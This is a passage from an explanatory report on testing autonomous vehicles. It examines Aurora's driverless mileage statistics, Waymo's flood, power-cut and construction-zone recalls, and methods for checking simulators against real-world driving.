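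The number would be more useful if Kodiak also published which claims remained, how it weighted them and how often it had added or reopened claims. Aurora announces when it has closed a safety case, so there is no percentage to interpret. But outsiders still have to trust Aurora's judgement that the evidence was good enough.

### Observers and outside scrutiny

Aurora's "driverless" trucks have usually had someone in the driver's seat. A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). Aurora said that no safety or technical problem prompted the request, and that observers did not interact with the truck in driverless mode. The observers monitored the trip and could help after a breakdown.

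Aurora removed the observer by using trucks from a different manufacturer, International. In July 2026 it launched a second generation of its system on them with nobody in the front seats, although a member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the back on some trips. Paccar has not changed its position. Its chief executive said that month that it did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Paccar's reluctance deserves some attention because it is still Aurora's partner and would benefit from Aurora's success, but it may have as much to do with liability or reputation as with evidence about safety.

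The safety company Edge Case has reviewed Aurora's safety case and, according to Aurora, found it well structured, in line with leading industry practice and actively maintained. A safety case can have these useful qualities and still rely on a simulation that uses the wrong value for tyre grip. An outside reviewer would have to examine the test results to find such an error.

Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Kodiak now hauls produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver. The industry's history is also a reason for caution. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) describes the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects,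 although he sees some hope in Aurora's recent progress.

### What 440,000 miles can show

Aurora reported more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, with no collisions that it attributed to its system. To see how much this shows, suppose that the chance of an attributed collision is p in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving N miles without one is then:

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

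The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a collision-free record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pN) = 0.05 gives pN = 3.0, so p is about 3/N, the same rule used earlier for drone flights. For 250,000 miles, the bound is 3/250,000, or about one collision per 83,000 miles. The true rate could be far lower, but that can't be established from the mileage alone.

By the end of June 2026, the total had risen to nearly 440,000 miles. If there were still no attributed collisions, the bound would be one per 147,000 miles.

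Human-driven trucks do better than either bound. In recent years, large trucks in the United States have traveled about 330 billion miles a year, and roughly half a million of them a year have been in police-reported crashes. That is about one truck per 660,000 miles, or about one per 57 million miles for fatal crashes.

| Miles without a collision | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 per 83,000 miles |
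| 440,000 | 1 per 147,000 miles |
| 2 million | 1 per 667,000 miles |
| 171 million (no fatal crashes) | 1 fatal crash per 57 million miles |

At the average human crash rate, a fleet could be expected to have 0.67 crashes in 440,000 miles, with about a 51% chance of having none. A fleet with twice that crash rate would still have a 26% chance of a clean record. Aurora's record therefore rules out a very dangerous system, but it doesn't yet show whether the system is safer than human drivers or somewhat worse.

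The comparison also unfairly favors Aurora in two ways. First, the human figure includes crashes that other drivers caused, while Aurora counts only collisions it attributes to its own system. If truck drivers cause half of their crashes, the comparable human rate is one crash per 1.3 million miles, and Aurora needs about four million miles without such a collision to match it. Second, human drivers also work on city streets and in snow, while Aurora has mostly driven on highways in good weather.

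More trucks would settle part of the question quickly. If 200 trucks each drove 500 miles a day, they would cover two million miles in 20 days. But reaching 171 million miles would take almost five years, and by then Aurora would have changed the software many times. It has already changed the hardware, so most of the 440,000 miles come from an older version of the system. Those miles are still evidence about the parts that stayed the same, but adding up miles from different versions assumes that no update made the truck worse.

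The record provides the least evidence about rain. Aurora validated driverless trips in rain only with the release it announced in February 2026, so the first 250,000 miles include little or no driving in rain. If 10% of the 190,000 miles since then were wet, that would be 19,000 miles. Even with no collisions over that distance, the upper bound on the collision rate would be one per 6,300 miles. That is about 100 times the average human rate for all weather, and another million dry miles would not change it.

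Aurora's trucks had covered over 4.5 million commercial miles by the end of January 2026, most of them with human operators on board. These supervised miles could include plenty of rain, but they can't simply go into the formula, because an operator who brakes in time prevents a collision that would have counted against the software. Engineers have to simulate what the truck would have done without the operator, and in rain the result depends on whether the simulator models grip and visibility correctly.

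## Robotaxis on flooded roads and at dark traffic lights

Aurora can keep its trucks out of bad weather only if someone knows about the weather in time. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adopted similar weather limits in April 2026 after a flood swept away one of its cars. A month later, streets in Atlanta flooded before any official warning, and several of its cars got stuck.

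### The flood in San Antonio

Waymo began operating in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that floodwater stranded one of the company's empty cars there in early April. On 20 April, a second empty car drove into a flood. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at the city's airport that day.

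Waymo described the second incident in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and local news reports give this sequence:

1. The car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit.
2. It detected water that was potentially too deep to drive through.
3. It slowed down but kept going.
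4. The water swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo recovered it days later, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026).

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and on 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. Every car in the fleet ran software with this fault, whereas a human driver's misjudgment of a flood would affect only one car.

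The filing's chronology starts on 20 April and leaves out the earlier stranding. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the same fault caused both incidents, or whether Waymo could have learned enough from the first to prevent the second.

### Detecting water and choosing a response

The car in San Antonio detected the hazard, so its failure lay mainly in what it did next. A self-driving system has to estimate how dangerous the water is and then compare the risks of each action. In simplified form, it should stop if:

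chance that the water is too deep × cost of driving into deep water > cost of stopping

Stopping is risky because another vehicle might hit the car from behind, especially on a fast road. Suppose driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as stopping. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 0.2%. If the developers had set the ratio at 10, the car would drive on until the chance exceeded 10%. At a 5% chance, a car using the first ratio would therefore stop while one using the second drove on, even if their sensors and estimates were identical.

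Waymo has not published how its software makes this choice. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the accident to the lack of a rule that made the car stop for water, but the filing doesn't give that much detail. The defect affected only faster roads, so the software may have given a lot of weight to the danger of stopping in traffic, but this is a guess.

Slowing down is a sensible response to a large puddle because it makes a car less likely to lose its grip on the road, but it does little to protect the car from deep water. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars, and this can happen whatever the car's speed.

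Depth is hard to see from the surface, but a car with an accurate map of road heights could estimate it:

depth at the lowest point ≈ distance from the water's edge to the lowest point × slope of the road

If the road slopes down at 3% and its lowest point is 20 metres beyond the water's edge, the water there is about 60 cm deep. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars estimate depth this way.

The distinction between detection and response also matters for testing. If an engineer had tested the software by showing it recordings of flooded roads and counting how often it detected the water, the San Antonio car would have passed. To find the fault, the engineer would need a closed-loop test that fails any car that enters deep water.

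### Why the restrictions did not work in Atlanta

As an interim remedy, Waymo added weather-related controls on its operations and changed the cars' maps. It kept cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. These measures changed where and when the cars drove, but Waymo was still developing the software to change how a car responded to a flood.

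On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one car needed recovery, while "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". It said the storm was unpredicted and rapid, so the flooding began before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. It said these alerts are one of several inputs to its weather monitoring.

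The restrictions could therefore help only when a warning arrived early enough. If, for example, warnings came in time for 80% of floods, the restrictions would prevent up to 80% of encounters with floodwater, but in the other 20% of floods the car would behave much as it did before the recall. Even a timely warning takes a while to act on, since a car with a passenger has to finish the trip or find somewhere to stop.

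Other inputs, such as rain gauges and radar, might have revealed the risk sooner. Waymo has not said what they showed that afternoon or why they did not trigger a pause.

One passenger's trip suggests that Atlanta's failures also differed from the one in San Antonio. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, spent two and a half hours on what is normally a 20-minute commute, and her car got stuck three times:

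- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A remote agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out on its own.
- Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, although cars were getting through more easily in the left lane, which had less water. An agent reversed it out again.

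If Knudsen's account of the second incident is right, the car may not have detected the water, or may have judged it harmless. In either case, a rule requiring cars to stop for dangerous water would not have helped. The first incident shows a weakness in pulling over, which developers often treat as the safe response to trouble, as Aurora does with its trucks. In a flood, the nearest place to stop may be the lowest ground.

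The restrictions may not have covered these places anyway, because the recall concerned floods on faster roads and one car's trouble began in a car park. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather service would predict.

According to the filing, Waymo applied the interim remedy on 20 April, a month before the Atlanta incident, and it consisted of operating limits and map changes. The incident is therefore evidence that the limits were inadequate, but it did not test the final software fix, which did not yet exist. The Next Web's article instead describes the incident as the failure of a software patch that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks earlier.

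### Pauses and the final remedy

Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had already been closed to riders since late April. About a week later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Atlanta had reopened. Waymo said in a statement that it had resumed service in every city where it had paused, but the newspaper reported in the same article that San Antonio was still paused.

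NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, lists the remedy as "not supplied" and requires an amended filing. As of early December 2026, no amended filing with a final remedy appears to be public. Waymo may have improved the software since May without announcing it, but outsiders have no description of a fix to check.

The next large flood came in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, then paused the service at about 11:00, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, an incident register. Some cars were still caught, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several caused traffic jams.

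*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a robotaxi stopped where water coming up through manhole covers had flooded two lanes, and blocked one of the few lanes that traffic could still use. Stopping would have been the right choice in San Antonio, but on Oak Street a human driver would probably have watched other cars get through and followed them. A test that gives full marks for stopping at water would miss this failure, so engineers also need to score whether the car blocks a usable lane.

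### What Waymo had said about testing for bad weather

Six months before the San Antonio flood, Waymo wrote in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snow. To prepare for new weather, the company collects data on public roads, stages extreme situations on closed courses, and then practises in simulation all year round. It gave a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans as an example of a rare event that simulation could prepare its cars for.

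Waymo did not mention floods in the post, but the post was mainly about snow, so this doesn't show that it had left them out of its tests. Still, a company can truthfully report success in "rain" without having solved flooding, and readers can't tell from that word which conditions it covers. To drive safely in a heavy shower, a car has to see through the drops and brake on a wet surface, whereas in a flood it has to judge whether there is still a usable road under the water.

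Waymo also wrote that each car acts as a mobile weather station and shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city. Sharing data this way could in principle make up for late official warnings, since the first car to meet deep water could alert the others. The company has not said whether any car in Atlanta raised such an alert.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a more powerful simulator, the Waymo World Model. It is a neural network, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates artificial camera and lidar data for situations that cars rarely or never encounter. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

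Waymo could therefore generate scenes of a flooded street about two months before the accident. But the company did not say whether it had tested its driving software in such scenes, how many it had generated, or what counted as passing. The example also came from a residential street, while the defect concerned faster roads.

As with trucks in rain, the simulator has to calculate what the water does to the car as well as produce realistic images. Engineers could avoid modelling the water precisely by ending the test as a failure as soon as the car enters water deeper than a chosen limit.

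### The San Francisco power cut

Unlike a flood, a power cut can affect a whole city within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections.

Waymo explained the cause a few days later. It had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars could do this on their own, and by Waymo's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. During the power cut, so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

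An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so the team can answer 20 requests a minute. During a power cut, each moving car asks for help once every ten minutes on average. A car waiting for an answer makes no new requests.

With 100 cars in the affected area, the team receives just under ten requests a minute. Somebody is nearly always free, and each car waits about 30 seconds. With 300 cars, the team would receive 30 requests a minute if every car were moving, which is more than it can answer. Cars then accumulate in the queue until those still moving make only 20 requests a minute:

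cars stopped = total cars − (answers per minute / requests per moving car per minute)

For 300 cars, this is 300 − 20/0.1 = 100. Each stopped car waits an average of 100/20 = 5 minutes.

| Cars in the affected area | Requests answered per minute | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 300 | 20 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 600 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |

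A fleet six times as large therefore has 80 times as many stopped cars. This also explains why Waymo's procedure could work well in smaller power cuts, as the company said it had, and then fail in a large one. The delay is small with up to about 200 cars, so it would be hard to predict from experience with 100 cars what happens with 300.

A simulation might test one car at one dark traffic light. The car stops, asks for help, gets an answer after 30 seconds and crosses safely. Engineers could repeat this a million times with different intersections, traffic and lighting, and the car would pass every time, because a remote worker would always be free. The fault appears only when the test includes many cars that share the same small team of remote workers.

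This makes the power cut a common-cause failure. Remote workers help when the software can't confidently handle a situation, which works well if cars need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help at once. A useful test would have simulated the whole fleet during a citywide outage, with realistic staffing and response times. Waymo could also have tested the remote team by sending it many artificial requests at once, as companies do with websites before a busy day. Waymo hasn't said whether it ran either kind of test before December.

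The real situation could be worse than the example, because stopped cars hold up other traffic and can block staff who come to move them. The example also assumes that every request takes 30 seconds, but a worker may need longer to study a jammed intersection.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. In the example, if each car sent half as many requests for help, 300 cars would send no more than 15 a minute and the long queue would disappear. Hiring five more workers would have a similar effect. Reducing requests is cheaper than hiring, but it removes some human checks, so it is safe only if the software rarely makes mistakes at dark signals. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that such mistakes are rare, although Waymo did not say how many involved a remote check.

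The same problem can arise in a flood. Knudsen's car needed a remote agent twice, and her first estimate for roadside help was 54 minutes. If the storm had trapped 50 cars instead of a handful, the wait would probably have been much longer.

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis have shown the same weakness as Waymo's. In April 2026, more than a hundred of them stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan during a mass outage, according to The Next Web.

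### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents up to May, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) describes the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
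| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs that they did not recognise. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the floods, some cars may have detected the danger and still responded wrongly.

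The June update was meant to correct both faults, and it also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It did not solve the problem, as there were 11 incidents after it, compared with 13 in spring. The update may still have had an effect, but the two counts are not enough to tell, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period or how many closures they passed.

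The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another, as one would expect when many cars run the same software and meet the same kind of closure. The operator therefore has to spot the first mistake quickly and warn or stop the other cars. Amazon failed to do this with its drones after the first one hit a crane in Arizona.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department cited two recent incidents. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to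 KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

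Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Unlike floods, construction zones are usually planned in advance, so Waymo could obtain closure schedules from road authorities and add them to its maps. It says it introduced measures in June to identify planned zones better. The incidents recurred in autumn, which suggests that schedules were missing or out of date, or that the cars still had trouble recognising closures on the road.

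A third problem also returned after a fix. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it. A company can confirm that new software handles the recorded incidents, but the software can still fail in a slightly different situation, such as when the bus stops in another place or workers arrange the cones differently.

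### A good average and rare failures

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Analyzing more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but it covers about 600 times the distance Aurora's driverless trucks had driven by the same date, so luck is a much less likely explanation than it would be for Aurora's record.

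Poor performance in floods would hardly change this figure. Suppose that human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have had about 194. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 was flooded, or 2,700 miles in total, and that the cars had an injury crash every 100 flooded miles. That would be 2,500 times the average human rate, but it would add only 27 crashes. The total would be about 221, still 80% fewer than for human drivers. Chance alone could change the count by as much.

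The recorded failures affected the average even less, because most of them injured nobody. The San Antonio car was empty when the creek swept it away. The cars that stalled in the power cut blocked traffic, and those that entered closed lanes hit nobody. An injury-crash rate measures an important outcome, but it excludes these incidents, even though a passenger in the San Antonio car could have drowned.

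Waymo's pauses may also skew the comparison slightly in its favour. As with Aurora's trucks, the human figures may include crashes that happened in bad weather while Waymo's cars were parked. Parking the cars does protect the public, so the lower number of injuries is real, but it is weak evidence of how well the cars would handle a storm.

The average is the better guide for someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi on an ordinary day, and it strongly favours Waymo. It is much less useful to a city planning for emergencies because, as with the slow legs of the 20-leg route, it doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 100 cars stall on the same evening, they can delay ambulances across the city. City officials would learn more from figures for the worst hours, such as how many cars were stopped in traffic at once and how long it took to clear the last one.

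## Checking the simulator against the real world

Waymo can generate convincing images of a flooded street, but the images don't show whether a simulated car would behave there like a real one. The most direct check is a paired test, in which engineers run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality and compare the results. Paired tests can supply much of the evidence manufacturers of automated vehicles need to show that their simulators are credible, which an EU regulation already requires and new UN rules will require once they take effect.

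### How a paired test works

Engineers record a real run on a track or road, including the positions of other vehicles and obstacles. They rebuild the scene in the simulator, run the same version of the driving software there, and compare the two runs' sensor readings, vehicle paths and test results. The runs can match on one of these measures and differ on another. If a simulated van stops 20 cm short of a barrier and the real one touches it, their paths nearly match but only the simulated van passes the test.

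Comparing average pass rates is not enough. Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios in both settings:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 85 | 5 |
| Fails in the simulator | 5 | 5 |

The simulator missed half of the real failures, and half of the failures it predicted were false alarms. Comparing averages doesn't reveal these errors, because the failure rate is 10% in both the simulator and the real world. Engineers waste time on the false alarms, and the missed failures can reach the public.

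### Failures that occur in only one setting

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran paired tests with a small car on indoor tracks. One of their two driving systems was a neural network, trained on real laps, that steered directly from camera images. The other used lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them.

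The researchers tested both systems in full simulation, in reality, and in two settings in between. In one, the real car drove on the real track but received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
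|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On an easier layout, both systems passed every run in all four settings. On the harder layouts, the simulator's scores for the camera system were too low for one room and too high for the other, so no fixed correction would have made them accurate for both.

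To find out why the lidar system failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so the real-world failures came from errors in detecting obstacles. The simulator's lidar data was too clean to produce those errors.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in their simulation models (*Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*). Such a simulation can show whether a car brakes hard enough once it has detected a pedestrian, but it would have missed all four real failures of the lidar system.

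The study is small. Even if the lidar system's true failure rate at the bend were the same in both settings, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur about 8% of the time. The car also moved at roughly walking pace on a dry floor. Perception mattered more than vehicle dynamics in that test, but vehicle dynamics could matter more for a loaded truck braking on a wet highway.

In other tests, the team distorted the camera images of a simulated car and a real one in the same ways. Most of the resulting failures occurred in both settings, but some occurred in only one (Stocco, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, lecture). The two cars' steering commands had similar distributions, but the cars took different paths around the track, so engineers who compared only the commands would have missed the difference.

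Comparing images can also mislead. Stocco reports that common measures of similarity between single images correlated weakly at best with the driving software's errors, and several sometimes correlated in the opposite direction from what was expected.

### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

In March 2025, the Canadian self-driving truck developer Waabi announced that its simulator had a realism score of 99.7%. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, explains the method in *Simulator realism* (2025). Waabi recreates a recorded drive, including the traffic, weather and road surface, and lets the same software drive through it. It then compares the simulated truck's path with the real one:

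realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says that when a truck travels 30 metres, the simulator predicts positions to within 10 cm. That is an error of 0.33%, or a score of 99.7%. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, and Waabi runs many thousands of them.

One strength of the method is that it is a closed-loop test, so small errors can build up as they would on a road. Another is that it compares drives one by one. Urtasun points out that a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons, with vehicles braking for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and for scraps of tyre on the real highway. A comparison of averages would not detect this mismatch.

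However, the score is an average. If 990 of 1,000 drives scored 99.9% and the other ten, all in heavy rain, scored 80%, the average would still be 99.7%. Waabi's announcement gives no breakdown by weather. Its five examples, which scored between 99.0% and 99.8%, show trucks changing lanes, taking an exit and making room for merging traffic.

Dividing by distance can also make a serious error look small. Suppose a truck drives 400 metres and brakes for a stalled car. In simulation it stops half a metre short of the car, but the real truck needs about a metre more to stop and hits it. The final positions differ by at most about a metre, or 0.25% of the distance, so the drive could score above 99.7% even though the simulator missed the crash. Waabi did not publish how often the simulated and real drives matched on whether the truck had driven safely.

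The error could also matter more by the end of a run. If it grew by 10 cm every 30 metres, it would reach two metres after 20 seconds at highway speed. An error that large is harmless along the length of an empty road, but sideways it is more than half the width of a US highway lane.

Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that matching results across many situations would basically prove there is no difference between simulation and the real world. This holds at most for the kinds of situation Waabi compared. Every comparison starts from a recorded drive, so the score can't cover conditions the trucks had never encountered. The Transport Topics article also quotes Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival developer Wayve, who called the match "a strong result" but said its significance was unclear without technical details. Wayve uses a mix of real and virtual tests, partly because real roads produce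 interactions that a simulator may not.

When Waabi announced the score, it planned to remove the human from the cab later in 2025. In 2026 it was still waiting for the truck manufacturer Volvo to finish its validation, and expected deployment in early 2027. By December its trucks were already delivering materials to a data centre project in West Texas, according to *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* (2026), though it is unclear whether anyone was on board.

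### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

A simulator can help estimate a real-world average even if it doesn't match reality exactly. Suppose a delivery company wants to know how late its vans will be in a new city. It drives 100 real routes, and the vans are 12 minutes late on average. In simulation, the same 100 routes average 10 minutes late, but adding thousands of other routes lowers the average to 8 minutes. This suggests that the 100 routes were harder than usual, so 12 minutes is probably too high an estimate for the whole city.

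Statisticians correct for this with a control-variate estimate:

corrected mean = real mean − b × (simulated mean on the paired routes − simulated mean on all routes)

With b = 1, the corrected mean is 12 − (10 − 8) = 10 minutes. If the simulator is always two minutes too optimistic, that doesn't affect the corrected mean, because the same error is in both simulated means and cancels out.

The best value of b depends on how closely simulated and real results vary together. When simulation is abundant, it is:

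b = correlation × standard deviation of real results / standard deviation of simulated results

If the correlation is 0.8 and the standard deviations are 10 minutes for real routes and 8 for simulated ones, b is 0.8 × 10/8 = 1. The simulator then accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in real lateness, leaving 36% to average out over the real tests. The 100 real routes therefore give the same precision as about 100/0.36 = 278 routes without simulation, and the standard error falls from 1 minute to 0.6.

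| Correlation | What 100 real tests are worth with unlimited simulation | With 500 extra simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 126 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 214 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 | 403 |

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied the method to a self-driving car. They had 138 real drives through intersections, simulated versions of the same drives, and 781 additional simulated drives. For the average distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.99. The correction reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%, making it as precise as an uncorrected estimate from about 807 real drives. With the same number of simulated drives, a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by at most 85%.

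The correlation may have been so high because the simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives. The positions of the other vehicles came from the recordings, and those positions largely determine how close the car gets to other vehicles. A simulator that has to generate its own traffic would probably show a lower correlation.

The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately it followed speed commands in 200 real trials. The correlation with simulation was only 0.07, and the correction reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used some of the paired trials to train a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the trials used for training could no longer count toward the average, so the variance fell by only 6% overall. Luo and colleagues state that matching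 this result without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials, but based on the variances they report, the figure should be about 6%, or 213 trials instead of 200.

### Why the correction fails for missing conditions

The correction assumes that the real tests are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet. Suppose floods affect 1% of the company's routes. In the simulator, a flood adds 20 minutes to a route, but in reality the van gets stuck, which adds 400 minutes. Floods therefore add 4 minutes to the real average (1% of 400) but only 0.2 minutes to the simulated one.

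If the 100 real routes include no floods, the correction adds only the simulator's 0.2 minutes. The estimate is then 3.8 minutes too low, although its 95% margin is only about 1.2 minutes. The margin is misleading because the company calculated it, along with the correlation and b, entirely from dry routes, so even a high correlation doesn't show how well the simulator handles water.

If 1% of routes are flooded, a random sample of 100 routes has a 37% chance of including no flooded ones (0.99^100 = 0.37), and a company that tests only in good weather will never include any. More simulation doesn't help, as with the missing-conditions formula. The company has to test some flooded routes on purpose, estimate their average separately, and weight it by how often floods occur.

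Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data from unusually interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. Their method also estimates only averages, so it can't show how bad the worst 1% of drives are.

### Calibration and domain randomisation

When a paired test shows a difference, engineers can calibrate the simulator by adjusting its settings until its results match real measurements. This can correct a wrong value for tyre grip or motor power, but several combinations of settings may fit the same measurement.

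In the wet-road braking example for Aurora's trucks, engineers who calibrated the simulator only at 65 mph could not tell which reaction time and deceleration were right. A truck with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared stops from that speed in 155 metres, and so does one with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 3.35. From 30 mph, however, the first truck stops in 37 metres and the second in 40.

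Lambertenghi and colleagues found a similar fault in their simulated car. At the tested steering settings, the real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres in both directions. The researchers suggest the original calibration probably used right turns. A test track with only right-hand bends would have hidden most of the error.

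Some simulator settings will remain uncertain, so developers use domain randomisation, which means varying those settings at random between runs. For example, they might change the road's grip and the camera's brightness. A system that does well across the whole range will probably cope with the real values, as long as they fall within that range.

Randomly varying the simulator's settings between runs can reveal that a system depends on one exact setting, but it misses problems with anything the developers left fixed. It can also make dangerous combinations rarer in simulation than in reality. If low grip, poor visibility and heavy traffic each occur independently in 10% of runs, all three occur together in one run in 1,000. If rain causes all three on 10% of real days, the combination is 100 times as common in reality.

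Random variation is also a poor substitute for real structure. The route planner RRNCO, for example, did much better after training on real street distances than on randomly distorted ones.

A recent form of randomisation uses generative AI to change the season, weather or time of day in simulated camera images. Stocco reports that this exposed failures in places where the driving system had previously seemed error-free. But like adding rain only to a truck's camera images, this tests the car's perception and not its brakes.

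### Real hardware in a simulated world

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a vehicle's real computers, and sometimes other parts such as its brakes, to a simulator that feeds them artificial signals. This can expose timing faults that ordinary simulation misses. If a truck's computer takes a tenth of a second longer in dense traffic, the truck travels almost three metres further at 65 mph before it reacts. Engineers can also restart parts of the system during a simulated trip, which might have exposed TuSimple's outdated steering command. But the test can't show how a real lidar responds to spray if the simulator creates the lidar signal.

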